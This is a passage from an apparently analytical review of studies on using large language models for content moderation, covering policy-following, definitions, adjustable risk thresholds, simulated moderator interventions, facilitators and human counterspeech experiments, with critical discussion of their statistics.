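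The key follows the original labels, so it is also an imperfect guide to the two policies. A post labelled "neither" might still count as one that "could be considered offensive" under the strict policy, especially when the instruction says to remove doubtful cases. The permissive wording might allow a hateful post that contains no explicit dehumanisation. To establish how often the models disobeyed, someone would have to label the posts according to each policy.

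The appendix gives one baseline prompt for both subjects in the study, hate speech and medical misinformation, and that prompt asks about a "health claim". If the researchers used that wording for the Twitter posts, the baseline is a poor guide to how the models normally treat hostile language.

### Why a clear order can fail

The medical half of the same study has a better example of failure. The restrictive policy required the models to remove any claim without clear support from mainstream medicine. Under this policy, Llama reversed its decision on 17% of the false health claims it had allowed by default, and Mistral did so on 83% of those it had allowed. The answer key requires removal of these claims, so Llama's unchanged decisions are errors.

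Training may have made Llama reluctant to remove such claims, as the researchers argue. Llama may also have lacked the information to identify them as false, in which case ordering it to remove false claims wouldn't help. Applying a rule about toxicity depends less on facts, but a model can still miss the meaning of a coded insult, and telling it to be strict won't fix that.

Another possible cause is a conflicting instruction. Putting a site's written rules straight into the prompt is known as "policy-as-prompt". *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) points out that these rules usually sit below other layers of instruction, and that the model is supposed to follow them only if they don't conflict with the layers above. A site that uses a commercial service may not be able to see those layers. Barreto and colleagues chose open models to rule out this explanation.

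Random variation, by contrast, can make an order look more effective than it was. Some borderline posts enter the conflict set only because the model happened to remove them in the baseline run. The model would allow some of these posts in a second run even without a permissive policy, but if that run includes one, the change counts as a successful override. The study does not report a second baseline run.

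### Definitions and detailed rules

A site's rule usually includes a definition. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) tested whether including a definition helps, using four English hate speech collections in a set of experiments they call HATEDECIDE. They compared prompts that named only the task and the two possible labels with prompts that added the collection's own definition and a description of each label. Six of the seven models were "structured decision models", which choose from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. The seventh, CoPE, is a moderation model trained to apply whatever policy the user supplies.

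They measured the results with F1, which combines precision (P, the share of flags that are right) and recall (R, another name for the true-positive rate):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Their version, macro-F1, is the average of the F1 scores for hateful and non-hateful texts.

In 28 comparisons, covering seven models on four collections, the definition significantly improved macro-F1 in 8, lowered it in 8 and had no clear effect in 12. It changed between 2.8% and 28% of the labels given by the six decision models. For example, a version of Qwen3.5 4B changed its answer on 21% of the texts in one collection, from wrong to right on 7% and from right to wrong on 14%. CoPE agreed less with the existing labels in three of the four collections when it had the definition, even though it was built to apply definitions.

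These figures show that the models respond to definitions, but they don't show that the models misapply them, because the reference labels may not follow the definitions very closely. Röttger and colleagues' experiment suggests this, since people given only a short definition relied on their own opinions. HateXplain, one of the four collections, has no public annotation instructions, and Paschalides and colleagues borrowed its definition from an older collection.

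But this can't be the full explanation, because the collection on which Qwen3.5 4B did worse had very detailed guidelines and an expert to resolve disagreements. Röttger and colleagues rank it among the most prescriptive they reviewed. The model may be too small to apply a paragraph of conditions. The study also tested two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, but always with the definition, so it doesn't show whether definitions help larger models.

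In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) ran prompts with various definitions three times each. The answers were generally consistent, but in one stage of the tests, definitions that included exceptions tended to make them less consistent.

#### Splitting the rule into questions

Paschalides and colleagues also split each definition into questions, such as whether a text targets a group and whether it is abusive, and combined the answers with a fixed rule. On three of the collections, this method raised macro-F1 in 6 of 30 comparisons and lowered it in 11.

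The two commercial models flagged more texts when they answered separate questions than when they gave a direct verdict, which raised their recall and lowered their precision. The shift was in the same direction as in Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment with people. It is more striking here because the rules for combining answers generally required at least two to point towards hate, which should have reduced flagging. The commercial models may also need less evidence to report a fact than to give a verdict, although nobody has tested that explanation directly.

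#### Longer policies

Detailed policies have a better record. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, many with images, using the network's own categories. They then gave models increasing amounts of the policy. The category descriptions are 242 words long, the reasons behind the policy 1,574, and the detailed rules and exceptions 1,198.

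The detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60 on randomly chosen posts, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation.

A higher threshold could account for much of that gain. Only 2.7% of the random posts were unsafe, so a model that flags too many posts produces mostly false alarms, and almost any instruction that makes it flag fewer will raise its F1. The scores are also imprecise because the sample contained only about 27 unsafe posts.

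Llama Guard 4, a model trained to detect unsafe chatbot conversations, provides clearer evidence that a policy can help a model distinguish unsafe posts from harmless ones. When Majumdar and colleagues replaced its built-in categories with the Bluesky policy, it flagged fewer harmless posts from verified organisations (4.5% instead of 15.3%) and caught more of the unsafe posts that Bluesky had already moderated (61% instead of 53%). A change of threshold would have moved both figures in the same direction. The general-purpose model from which Llama Guard 4 was developed still did better on both measures.

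The results probably differ from HATEDECIDE's partly because the reference labels differ. The people who labelled the Bluesky posts applied the same categories the models received. The length of the instructions may matter too, as it did for Röttger and colleagues' raters.

It is less certain that detailed rules help with rudeness. The added rules came from the company that automates Bluesky's labels for sexual content, graphic images and self-harm, but human moderators assign the "rude" label, and their rules aren't public. When one open model called a post rude and another called it safe, the first tended to cite the definition of rudeness and the second the exceptions. Two of the researchers reviewed these cases and agreed on the better decision only 40% of the time.

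#### A permissive exception

Adding an exception to an instruction can make a model more lenient towards all content. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested this with 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. Members of the groups targeted by the slurs had judged whether each post used the slur in a derogatory sense or a reclaimed one, for instance with pride or affection.

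ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, estimates the probability that a text violates a given policy. When researchers added a sentence to the policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation, the average probability fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, as intended, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64.

Chance and Chang attribute the gain to a general drop in scores, not to a better ability to tell reclaimed posts from the others. Scores dropped more for reclaimed posts, so that ability may have improved slightly, but the F1 score is not evidence that it did. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed, so labeling every post as reclaimed would have produced an F1 of 0.74.

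The same study shows why a model's explanation is weak evidence that it applied a rule. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt improved some models' verdicts and worsened others', but the explanations used the definitions' vocabulary in both cases. The word "reclamatory", which appeared only in the prompt with definitions, became one of the most characteristic words in explanations of why a post was derogatory. A site that reads such explanations to check whether its moderation model applies the rules could easily be misled.

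### Three criteria for the same text

Comparing a model with one set of labels can't show whether it would switch to a different rule when told to. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* tests this directly, with three criteria for the same text:

- **Appearance:** the text is unsafe if offensive or otherwise sensitive expressions are explicit, repeated, severe or dominant. A brief or mild one is safe.
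- **Intention:** the text is unsafe if its author endorses or encourages harmful behaviour. Quoting or criticising it is safe.
- **Demonstration:** the text is unsafe if it contains practical instructions for harmful behaviour. Merely asking for them is safe.

A question about how to kill someone and get away with it is unsafe under the intention criterion, but it is safe under the demonstration criterion because it contains no instructions. Llama 3.1 70B classified it as unsafe under both.

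No collection has separate labels for these criteria, so the researchers derived them. Without being given the criteria, GPT-4.1 scored each text from 0 to 10 on six features, including offensive vocabulary, support for what the text describes, and step-by-step detail. Fixed formulas then turned the scores into labels. For example, a text counts as unsafe in appearance if its vocabulary score is above 2. The researchers call the six-feature description DECO, short for Diagnostic Evaluation of Content.

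For each pair of criteria, same-label pair accuracy covers the texts that have the same label under both, and different-label pair accuracy covers the rest. On either measure, a text counts as correct only if the model gives the right answer under both criteria. A model that ignores the criteria and always gives the same answer to the same text scores zero on different-label pairs. Coin tosses would score 25% on either measure.

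On 20,000 texts from Civil Comments, the results for the two strongest models were:

| Criteria compared | GPT-5.2, same label | GPT-5.2, different label | Gemini 2.5 Pro, same label | Gemini 2.5 Pro, different label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance and intention | 46% | 74% | 39% | 72% |
| Intention and demonstration | 99% | 29% | 99% | 25% |
| Appearance and demonstration | 57% | 80% | 40% | 81% |

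Surprisingly, the models in the first and third rows did better when the labels differed, probably because they flagged too many comments under the appearance criterion. A model that flags readily under that criterion gets the pair right when a comment is unsafe only in appearance, but wrong when the comment is safe under both criteria. The models therefore responded to the change of criterion, but their threshold for offensive vocabulary was lower than the formula's.

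The second row shows a different kind of failure. Most comments are presumably safe under both criteria, which makes the 99% less impressive. When the labels differed, both models usually got the pair wrong, mainly because they missed harmful intention. GPT-5.2 caught 33% of the intention violations in this collection and Gemini caught 25%, rates close to their scores on different-label pairs.

In a collection of real chatbot conversations, different-label accuracy for intention and demonstration was even lower, at 17% for GPT-5.2 and 7% for Gemini. Gemini again missed most violations of the intention criterion. GPT-5.2 caught 73% of them, so many of its errors must have come from finding instructions where the labels indicated none.

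These results depend on labels derived from another model's scores. Five people checked 200 texts, and a majority of them agreed with the labels on 82% of the texts for appearance, 84% for intention and 98% for demonstration. If errors in the appearance and intention labels were independent, both labels would be right for only about 69% of such texts (0.82 × 0.84), so a model that always agreed with people would score about 69% on pairs of those two criteria. The sample included extra difficult cases, so the labels are probably more accurate overall.

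People also disagreed with each other, and any two of them agreed on about 70% of the texts for both appearance and intention. The researchers chose the cut-offs in the formulas, but moving them did not change the main pattern. The comparison between models and the finding that intention is hard to separate from demonstration are more reliable than the exact percentages. Any over-flagging rate for appearance depends directly on how strict GPT-4.1 and the formula are.

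### A score with a movable threshold

If a site only wants to be stricter or more lenient about the same kinds of content, it may not need to reword the rule. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give each text a risk score from 0 to 100 and let the site choose the cut-off. A text that scores 45 would count as unsafe with a cut-off of 20 or 40, but safe with a cut-off of 60.

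The training data had only safe and unsafe labels, so another model first scored each text according to a written guide with five levels of severity. The researchers then rescaled the scores to fit the original labels, from 0 to 40 for safe texts and from 40 to 100 for unsafe ones. A score of 50 therefore became 20 if the text was labelled safe and 70 if it was labelled unsafe. FlexGuard, based on the small open model Qwen3 8B, learned from these adjusted scores. In a final stage of training, it received a higher reward the closer its score was to the target.

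Ding and colleagues collected 2,000 chatbot prompts and 2,000 chatbot responses, each with a human-checked severity label on a five-level scale from benign to extreme. The strict setting allows only benign texts, the moderate setting also allows low-risk texts, and the loose setting allows everything below high risk. The researchers gave GPT-5 and ByteDance's Doubao 1.8 written instructions for each setting. For Qwen3Guard, a moderation model, they used separate labelled examples to adjust the cut-off for each setting.

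| Method, on chatbot prompts | Strict F1 | Moderate F1 | Loose F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard, cut-offs of 20, 40 and 60 | 80.6 | 83.6 | 76.6 |
| FlexGuard, cut-offs chosen on labelled examples | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5, written instructions | 71.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 |
| Doubao 1.8, written instructions | 78.1 | 79.9 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3Guard, adjusted cut-off | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| Flagging every prompt | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |

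The last row is calculated from the make-up of the collection. Half the texts are benign and the rest are split equally among the other four levels, so 50% of the texts are unsafe in the strict setting, 37.5% in the moderate one and 25% in the loose one. F1 tends to fall as unsafe texts become rarer, even if the rater is equally good in every setting. For example, a rater with a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% would have an F1 of 84 in the strict setting and 76 in the loose one.

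Ding and colleagues treat a large drop between settings as a sign that a moderator is brittle. About half of Qwen3Guard's 16-point drop could come from this arithmetic alone. Comparing moderators within a column is fairer, and FlexGuard leads in all three columns. Its lead is smaller on chatbot responses, where it averages 80.3 with adjusted cut-offs and 78.7 with fixed ones, compared with 77.4 for GPT-5.

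FlexGuard also had an advantage because its training scores came from the same kind of severity guide that defines the three settings. GPT-5 had a version of the guide in its instructions but was not trained on it. The texts are chatbot conversations about subjects such as violence, illegal activity and privacy, and only one of the seven categories covers hate and harassment. The results may not apply to rude comments under a news article.

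The method doesn't require a specially trained model, since a site can move the cut-off on any rater's scores. However, the site needs some human-labelled comments to choose the cut-off well.

A single toxicity score can't replace a rule that changes what counts as a violation. If a site decides to allow swearing but ban put-downs, "This bloody cycle lane is brilliant" should stay and "Did you even read this?" should go. A model that scores both for general toxicity may well give the swearing a higher score, and then no cut-off will remove the put-down and keep the praise. The site has to rewrite the instruction and check that the model follows it.

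## Neutral, empathising and prescriptive moderators: what they write

A site that flags a comment can hide it without telling the author, or it can send the author an intervention, a message asking for better behaviour next time. The site can instruct an LLM to write this message kindly or authoritatively, or without specifying either tone.

Fidone and colleagues made the best-known comparison of these three framings using COSMOS, their simulator of online discussions. The model given the three instructions wrote messages to simulated users but did not rate toxicity, so the results are not evidence about how framing affects ratings.

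### How COSMOS works

COSMOS runs every discussion twice, once without moderation and once with it. The same language model plays the moderator and all the users, and each user has a fixed profile. The 30 profiles combine demographic details from a US survey, such as age, income and political leaning, with personality traits in combinations found among Reddit users. COSMOS uses an uncensored version of SOLAR, an open model with about 10 billion parameters, because ordinary models avoid offensive language too reliably to simulate a hostile forum.

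A run lasts 50 rounds, and each agent acts once per round:

1. COSMOS decides at random whether the agent writes a new post or a comment. A post gets one of 20 topics, half of them harmless (food, music) and half contentious (abortion, gun control). A comment answers an existing text, usually a recent one.
2. The agent writes its text for the unmoderated feed.
3. The agent writes a second version for the moderated feed with the same random seed. If nothing in its prompt has changed, the two versions are identical.
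4. Perspective scores the moderated version.
5. If the score is above 0.6, the moderator writes an intervention, and COSMOS places it in the agent's memory. The agent's later prompts in the moderated feed all include it, until a newer intervention replaces it.

Each feed has about 1,500 texts (30 × 50). The feeds can differ even where an agent has never received an intervention, because milder posts attract milder replies. In the unmoderated feeds, the correlation between a text's toxicity and that of its replies was 0.39.

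The shared seed removes much, but not all, of the random variation. Adding an intervention to an agent's memory changes the agent's prompt, so the model may produce a different text for reasons unrelated to the intervention's content. COSMOS had no control condition with an irrelevant message, such as a notice about site maintenance, to measure how large these accidental changes are.

### The three moderator prompts

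All three prompts give the moderator the user's profile and the offending text. Fidone and colleagues print them in full in an extended version of the paper. They compare as follows:

| Part of the prompt | Neutral | Empathising | Prescriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Moderator of the social network | Same | Same |
| Finding the offence | Nothing | Identify the violations in the text | Identify the violations in the text |
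| Approach | Nothing | Use empathy and kindness | Use authority |
| Aim | Nothing | Convince the user to avoid inappropriate language in future | Warn the user about possible consequences |
| Task | Write up to 100 words addressing the text | Same | Same |

The neutral prompt differs from the other two in content as well as tone. It doesn't mention violations, so the moderator has to infer that the user has done something wrong. It also doesn't give the moderator an aim, so scolding the user, consoling them or arguing with them about gun control would all count as "addressing" the post.

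Comparing the empathising and prescriptive prompts is fairer, since both start by asking for the violations. But one asks the moderator to change the user's future language, while the other asks only for a warning.

For comparison, COSMOS also used one generic message for everybody. It politely tells the user that a recent post broke the guidelines by using offensive language, and asks them to avoid this in future.

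### The results of the five runs

The main measure is the relative change in total toxicity. Let U be the sum of all Perspective scores in the unmoderated feed and M the sum in the moderated feed. Then

ΔM = (M − U) / U.

If the scores add up to 300 without moderation and 276 with it, ΔM is −0.08, a reduction of 8%. Ten texts that score 0.1 count as much as one that scores 1.0, which is a questionable way to add up harm. In practice, most of the reduction came from the most toxic fifth of the texts.

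Fidone and colleagues ran five simulations and repeated the moderated feed for each kind of message. The version published at the AAAI conference gives these results:

| Message | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | −0.09‡ | 0.00 | −0.08† | −0.11† | −0.11† | −0.078 |
| Empathising | −0.10‡ | +0.06 | −0.06 | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.034 |
| Prescriptive | −0.05† | +0.06 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.016 |
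| Generic | −0.06† | +0.04 | −0.05 | −0.06 | +0.05 | −0.016 |

† p < 0.1; ‡ p < 0.01. The means are calculated from the rounded figures.

The neutral prompt has the largest average reduction and the most results marked as significant. The paper concludes that personalised moderation works best when the moderator is free to choose its approach. But three of the neutral prompt's four marked results are significant only at the lenient 10% level. At the usual 5% level, the neutral and empathising prompts each have one significant reduction, both in run 1, and the other two messages have none.

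The marks also don't reliably show how strong the evidence is. They come from a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether scores in one feed tend to rank lower than scores in the other. The test treats the texts as independent, but the same 30 agents wrote all of them and often answered each other. This can make a result look more certain than it is. The test also ignores the pairing of the two feeds, which can hide a real effect.

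When COSMOS banned agents at their second violation, total toxicity fell by an average of 53%, but the number of texts also fell by 45%. The average toxicity of the remaining texts therefore fell by only about 15% (0.468/0.55 = 0.85). The neutral messages lowered average toxicity by about 8% without removing any texts, roughly the same reduction as banning agents at their fifth violation.

### Comparing the framings with each other

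Each test in the paper compares one kind of message with no moderation. None compares two framings, and a significant result for one beside a non-significant result for another doesn't show that they differ. The published figures do allow a rough comparison, because all the messages faced the same five unmoderated feeds. The table treats each run as one observation and gives the advantage of the first message in percentage points:

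| Comparison | Runs in which the first did better | Average advantage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral and prescriptive | 5 of 5 | 6.2 | 3.4 to 9.0 |
| Neutral and generic | 5 of 5 | 6.2 | −0.7 to 13.1 |
| Neutral and empathising | 4 of 5 | 4.4 | −0.5 to 9.3 |
| Empathising and prescriptive | 3 of 5, one tie | 1.8 | −1.2 to 4.8 |

With five runs, these intervals depend heavily on the assumption that the differences follow a bell curve. A test that only counts wins cannot reach significance at the 5% level, even if one message wins all five runs (p = 0.06). Still, the neutral prompt's lead over the prescriptive one is fairly consistent. Its lead over the empathising prompt is less certain, and the empathising and prescriptive prompts do not clearly differ.

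That last comparison is the most informative about tone, because those two prompts are otherwise the most alike. The only fairly clear gap is between two prompts that also differ in whether they mention violations. COSMOS therefore offers little evidence that kindness works better than authority. It offers no evidence that a neutral tone works better than either, because the neutral prompt also lacks further instructions.

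The intervals cover only variation from the random seed. New runs with the same profiles, topics, model and prompts would probably give a similar ranking, but rewording the prescriptive prompt might change it, as the odd Gemini result in Zhang and Li's politeness study suggests. COSMOS tested only one wording of each prompt.

The results also don't support the claim that personalisation helps in general. The moderator was given the same profile and post for the prescriptive and neutral messages, so both were equally personalised. Yet on average the prescriptive messages did no better than the generic message.

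Fidone and colleagues suggest that freedom helps because the moderator can adapt its style to each case. When they mapped the messages by similarity, the neutral ones covered a wider area. However, the neutral prompt didn't contain the word "violation", so the moderator may have written about the subject of the post instead. With 20 subjects, this would also spread the messages out. Adding the line about violations to the neutral prompt would test this explanation. Giving agents interventions written for somebody else would test whether the tailoring matters.

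### What the simulated users add

The agents take account of an intervention partly because their prompts tell them to. Before an intervention, the prompt tells an agent to decide whether to use toxic language "based on your personality" and the topic or thread. Afterwards, it adds "past moderation" to that list. Real users get no such reminder, so the size of the reductions is a poor forecast for a real forum. The reminder can't explain the differences between the four kinds of message, because agents get it with all of them.

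The level of hostility in the simulation also depends on a single line of the users' prompt. Fidone and colleagues tried three versions:

| Instruction about toxic language | Texts scoring above 0.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03% |
| Decide on the basis of personality and context | 8.12% |
| Toxic language is allowed | 27.43% |

They sensibly chose the second because its scores came closest to those of real Reddit comments. But rewording the users' prompt changed toxicity far more than rewording the moderator's did, which shows how strongly the users' instructions control their behaviour.

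Formatting errors probably made the effects look smaller. In tests of the chosen prompt, about 28% of the outputs lacked the tags marking the start and end of a post. When this happens in the moderated feed, COSMOS copies the text from the unmoderated feed, so the intervention has no effect on that text. If the same share failed in the main runs, the true reductions could be up to about 40% larger (1/0.72 = 1.39). In a separate check, about 7% of posts and comments were repetitive nonsense.

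The simulated users do resemble real ones in some respects. Disagreeable agents wrote more toxic texts, as disagreeable Reddit users do, though the correlation between agreeableness and toxicity was stronger in the simulation (−0.32, against −0.18 on Reddit). This is evidence about who is hostile, but it doesn't show how hostile people react to a moderator. Fidone and colleagues acknowledge that those reactions need assessment by people, and only experiments with real users can settle the question.

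SOLAR also wrote both the moderators' interventions and the replies to them. A model may respond differently to text in its own style, and an uncensored model may write harsher warnings than a commercial one would. The three framings could well rank differently if a current model wrote the interventions. An exact replication will be impossible once Perspective closes.

### Facilitators and their own toxicity

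COSMOS scored the users' posts but not the moderator's messages. *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems* (Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos, 2025) scored both. It studied facilitators, who take part in a discussion to keep it civil and productive instead of just removing posts.

Their simulated discussions started from real Reddit arguments that had turned hostile. Each participant had a 30% chance of being a troll instructed to annoy the others. In each discussion, one of six open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families played everyone, including the facilitator. The researchers generated 30 discussions for each combination of model and facilitation strategy, 720 in all, and scored them with Perspective.

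The basic facilitator's prompt tells it to act as a human moderator who can warn and ban people but should speak only when absolutely necessary. The other two facilitators get the same prompt plus a summary of guidelines for human facilitators. One set of guidelines, from a platform for public comments on proposed regulations, calls for a positive tone, plain language, at most two questions per reply and action against personal attacks. The other, called "constructive communications", calls for warmth and listening, and bars the facilitator from making decisions or checking facts.

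| Facilitator | Facilitator's average toxicity | Participants' average toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.184 |
| Basic instructions | 0.061 | 0.154 |
| Moderation guidelines | 0.038 | 0.152 |
| Constructive communications | 0.041 | 0.144 |

The additional guidance lowered the toxicity of the facilitator's own messages by about a third. This is direct evidence that an instruction changes how a model writes to users, though all three scores are so low that few readers would find any of the messages rude. Both longer prompts combine advice on tone with advice on procedure, so either could have caused the drop.

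Participants were less toxic with any of the three facilitators than with none. The choice of facilitator mattered much less. The gap between the basic instructions and constructive communications is 0.010, which could easily be due to chance, since the comparison of constructive communications with no facilitator has a standard error of 0.011.

Tsirmpas and colleagues conclude that strategies shift the course of a whole discussion, based partly on the finding that toxicity rose slightly over time without a facilitator and fell slightly under constructive communications. But compared with the basic instructions, neither set of guidance made a significant difference to what a participant wrote straight after an intervention. Whether the participant was a troll, and how toxic they had been before, mattered far more.

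Part of the benefit of having a facilitator may come from how the simulation works. Each model saw only the last three comments, and when a facilitator answered every comment, two of those three were usually the facilitator's own calm messages rather than participants' comments. The participants may have written more mildly because they saw less hostility, whatever the facilitator wrote. Replacing the facilitator's comments with harmless filler would show how much of the benefit comes from this.

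### When a model chooses to intervene

In COSMOS, the moderator intervened only when a score exceeded 0.6. The facilitators in the 2025 simulations could decide for themselves when to speak. They were told to stay silent unless speaking was absolutely necessary, but under all three prompts they spoke at almost every opportunity. The main exception was Qwen 32B, whose discussions were also less toxic.

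The simulated participants were hardly more restrained, commenting 97% of the time when they could choose to stay silent. The habit therefore seems to come more from how chatbots learn to respond than from anything specific to moderating. But the discussions were full of trolls, so a good human facilitator might also have spoken often.

Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate*, compared models with people directly. Ten people and six open models read six-comment excerpts from real discussions, including Wikipedia disputes, radio programmes and formal debates. They rated from 1 to 5 how sure they were that a facilitator should encourage something, discourage something or do nothing. Removing garbled excerpts left 721.

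Most of the people preferred to do nothing in a large majority of cases. The models intervened much more readily and usually chose encouragement. In 36 excerpts, not one person agreed with the majority of the models. The individual answers for these excerpts were:

| Answer | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage | 5% | 52% |
| Discourage | 30% | 23% |
| Both | 4% | 19% |
| Do nothing | 61% | 6% |

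These are the most extreme disagreements, so the percentages don't describe the whole survey. In these cases, the models often recommended praise for exchanges that needed no comment, such as greetings or a long anecdote about a school. They also missed some hostility. In an argument about childcare, one user described pregnancy crudely to insult another. All ten people wanted to discourage this, but only two of the six models clearly chose discouragement, and three chose encouragement.

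The people's guidelines included a warning that too many interventions may annoy participants, but the models' main prompt did not, so the difference in instructions may explain some of the gap between people and models. The people were also graduates in the humanities and language technology whom the researchers had trained for the task, so working facilitators might have answered differently.

The researchers did test other wordings on a fifth of the excerpts. Two cautious versions warned against unnecessary interventions, and one of them asked for "surgical precision". A role-play version described the facilitator as "proactive", a concise version shortened the rules, and a descriptive version expanded on them. If the published similarity scores are simple shares of matching answers, these are the shares of answers that changed between versions:

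| Model | First cautious version and "proactive" version | Concise and descriptive versions | Average over all ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6% | 29% | 14% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 20% | 13% | 18% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 31% | 14% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19% | 26% | 21% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 34% | 29% | 23% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23% | 18% | 29% |

On average, a new wording changed about a fifth of the models' answers, so the researchers are too favourable when they describe the judgements as broadly consistent. None of these changes is random noise, because every model gave the same answers in all five runs of the original prompt.

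Llama 3.3 70B gave almost the same answers whether the prompt called for restraint or initiative, but changed nearly a third of them between two versions that asked for neither and described the task differently. For Qwen 2.5 32B, asking for restraint or initiative made slightly more difference than rewording the task description. The scores measure only how often the answers to two versions matched, so they don't show whether the cautious versions led to fewer interventions.

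A second experiment suggests that LLMs are not always over-eager to intervene. The same six models read a comment, along with up to three earlier ones, and answered 1 if they would intervene or 0 if they would not. The researchers then checked whether a facilitator had spoken next. OLMo 2 7B answered 1 almost every time. Llama 3.3 70B usually answered 0 in four of the five collections, where it identified only 6% to 16% of the points at which the facilitator had spoken. It identified 43% in the fifth, which consists of Wikipedia disputes.

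The models may have become more reluctant because of the new question, which no longer offered encouragement as an option. The excerpts were different too, so the two causes can't be separated. A classifier the researchers trained on these collections was more consistent than the LLMs, but it was far from accurate. In each collection, most of the interventions it predicted did not take place.

### Mediators in flame wars

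A mediator tries to calm both sides of a conflict. *From Moderation to Mediation* (Li, Alnaibari and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve LLMs as mediators on 737 Reddit threads with flame wars, long exchanges in which people attack each other instead of the argument. Each model first assessed how fair the arguments were and where the conflict escalated, then wrote an empathetic message to calm the participants down.

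Three commercial models proposed criteria for each thread, a fourth merged them and people checked the result. Llama 3 8B then scored the mediators' work from 1 to 10. The averages ranged from 7.81 for Llama 3.2 3B to 8.41 for two Claude 4.5 models. The range is narrow, and a judge as small as Llama 3 8B may not detect subtle differences between good messages.

Li and colleagues also simulated how users would reply to the six open models' mediation. The rate of negative words in the replies ranged from 25 for Qwen3 4B to 40 for Qwen 2.5 7B, while a measure of argumentativeness stayed between 6.0 and 6.4. They conclude that mediation makes the language calmer but hardly affects the disagreement. However, their table has no figures for the same threads without mediation, so the size of any improvement is unclear. The paper names two different models as the simulator. If it was Qwen3 4B, the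 same model wrote both the mediation with the best result and the replies to it.

Compared with an earlier collection of messages by trained human mediators, the models' messages were much longer and used a denser vocabulary, by about 1.5 to 1.7 standard deviations. They were also more neutral and better structured, but harder to read and less engaging. The human mediators had dealt with different conflicts, which may account for some of the difference.

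An instruction to be empathetic can therefore produce a long, formal message that an angry reader may not finish. COSMOS limited its interventions to 100 words, which probably reduced this problem. The flame-war study had no neutral or authoritative mediators, so it can't show whether the formality comes from the request for empathy or from the models' usual way of writing.

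## How people respond to empathetic and authoritative messages

The simulated users in COSMOS became slightly less toxic, on average, after every kind of message. Real people can also argue back, post less or leave. Most experiments on their reactions test counterspeech, which is a reply that challenges a hateful or abusive post. The reply usually comes from someone who appears to be another user and has no power to remove posts.

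### The two experiments behind the framings

COSMOS's empathising and prescriptive framings draw on two field experiments from 2021. In the first, Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021), in *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, searched Twitter for racist and xenophobic posts in English. They assigned the authors at random to a control group, which got no reply, or to one of three messages:

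- **Empathy:** a reply telling the author that such language "really hurts" African Americans who see it.
- **Warning:** a reminder such as "your friends and family can see this tweet too."
- **Humour:** a picture of an animal with a caption such as "Please stop tweeting."

Each user got one public reply within a day, from a neutral-looking account that a person controlled. The analysis covers 1,350 users, including 259 in the empathy group, 269 in the warning group and 538 controls. The main differences between the empathy group and the controls were:

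| Outcome | Difference | In standard deviations | p | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted the original tweet | +8.4 percentage points | +0.21 | 0.009 | 0.053 |
| Xenophobic tweets over four weeks | −1.3 | −0.10 | 0.056 | 0.112 |
| All tweets over four weeks | −91.6 | −0.13 | 0.039 | 0.112 |

None of the p-values is below 0.05 after correction for the six outcomes the researchers tested. However, a joint test of four outcomes found an effect of empathy (p = 0.017) but not of the warning (p = 0.633).

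The Immigration Policy Lab's *Empathy Helps Counter Hate Speech* describes the same result as around one-third fewer racist or xenophobic comments. This figure and 0.10 standard deviations can both be right, although a third sounds much larger. If a reduction of 1.3 tweets matches both figures, control users averaged about four xenophobic tweets, with a standard deviation of about 13, so a few prolific users must account for much of the total. At that standard deviation, the 95% interval for the effect runs from about 2.7 fewer tweets to 0.1 more.

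People who received the empathetic reply also posted fewer tweets overall, and the xenophobic share of their tweets, one of the preregistered outcomes, did not fall significantly. The reply may have made people post less without changing how they wrote.

The paper compares each message with sending no reply, but it doesn't report a test of the empathetic message against the warning. The warning also has little to do with authority, since it comes from a stranger and reminds people that they might embarrass themselves.

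In *Artificial intelligence against hate*, Bilewicz, Tempska and colleagues (2021) used a bot to reply to personal attacks on Reddit. The bot posed as an ordinary male user, using a bought account with a posting history, and waited three to six minutes before answering. It assembled replies in three styles from prepared modules. Disapproval messages expressed some understanding and then asked for kinder words. Norm messages praised good behaviour in general ("capability to imagine a different point of view is a wonderful quality"). Empathy messages drew attention to the person under attack ("let's keep in mind to be gentle, people are fragile").

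The outcome was the share of a user's comments that were personal attacks, over 60 days before and 60 days after:

| Message | Users | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproval | 208 | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| Norms | 141 | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| Empathy | 105 | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| None | 437 | 1.9% | 2.0% |

All three groups improved significantly compared with the controls, by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points, a reduction of less than one attack per 100 comments. The three styles did not differ significantly (p = 0.68).

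The improvement is also uncertain because the researchers did not assign users at random. The bot ran in two communities, and the controls came from others. Treated users entered the study just after an attack, perhaps during a heated period that would have passed anyway, while controls entered at a random moment. The analysis also excluded users who posted fewer comments afterwards than before, although posting less is the reaction that Hangartner and colleagues seem to have found.

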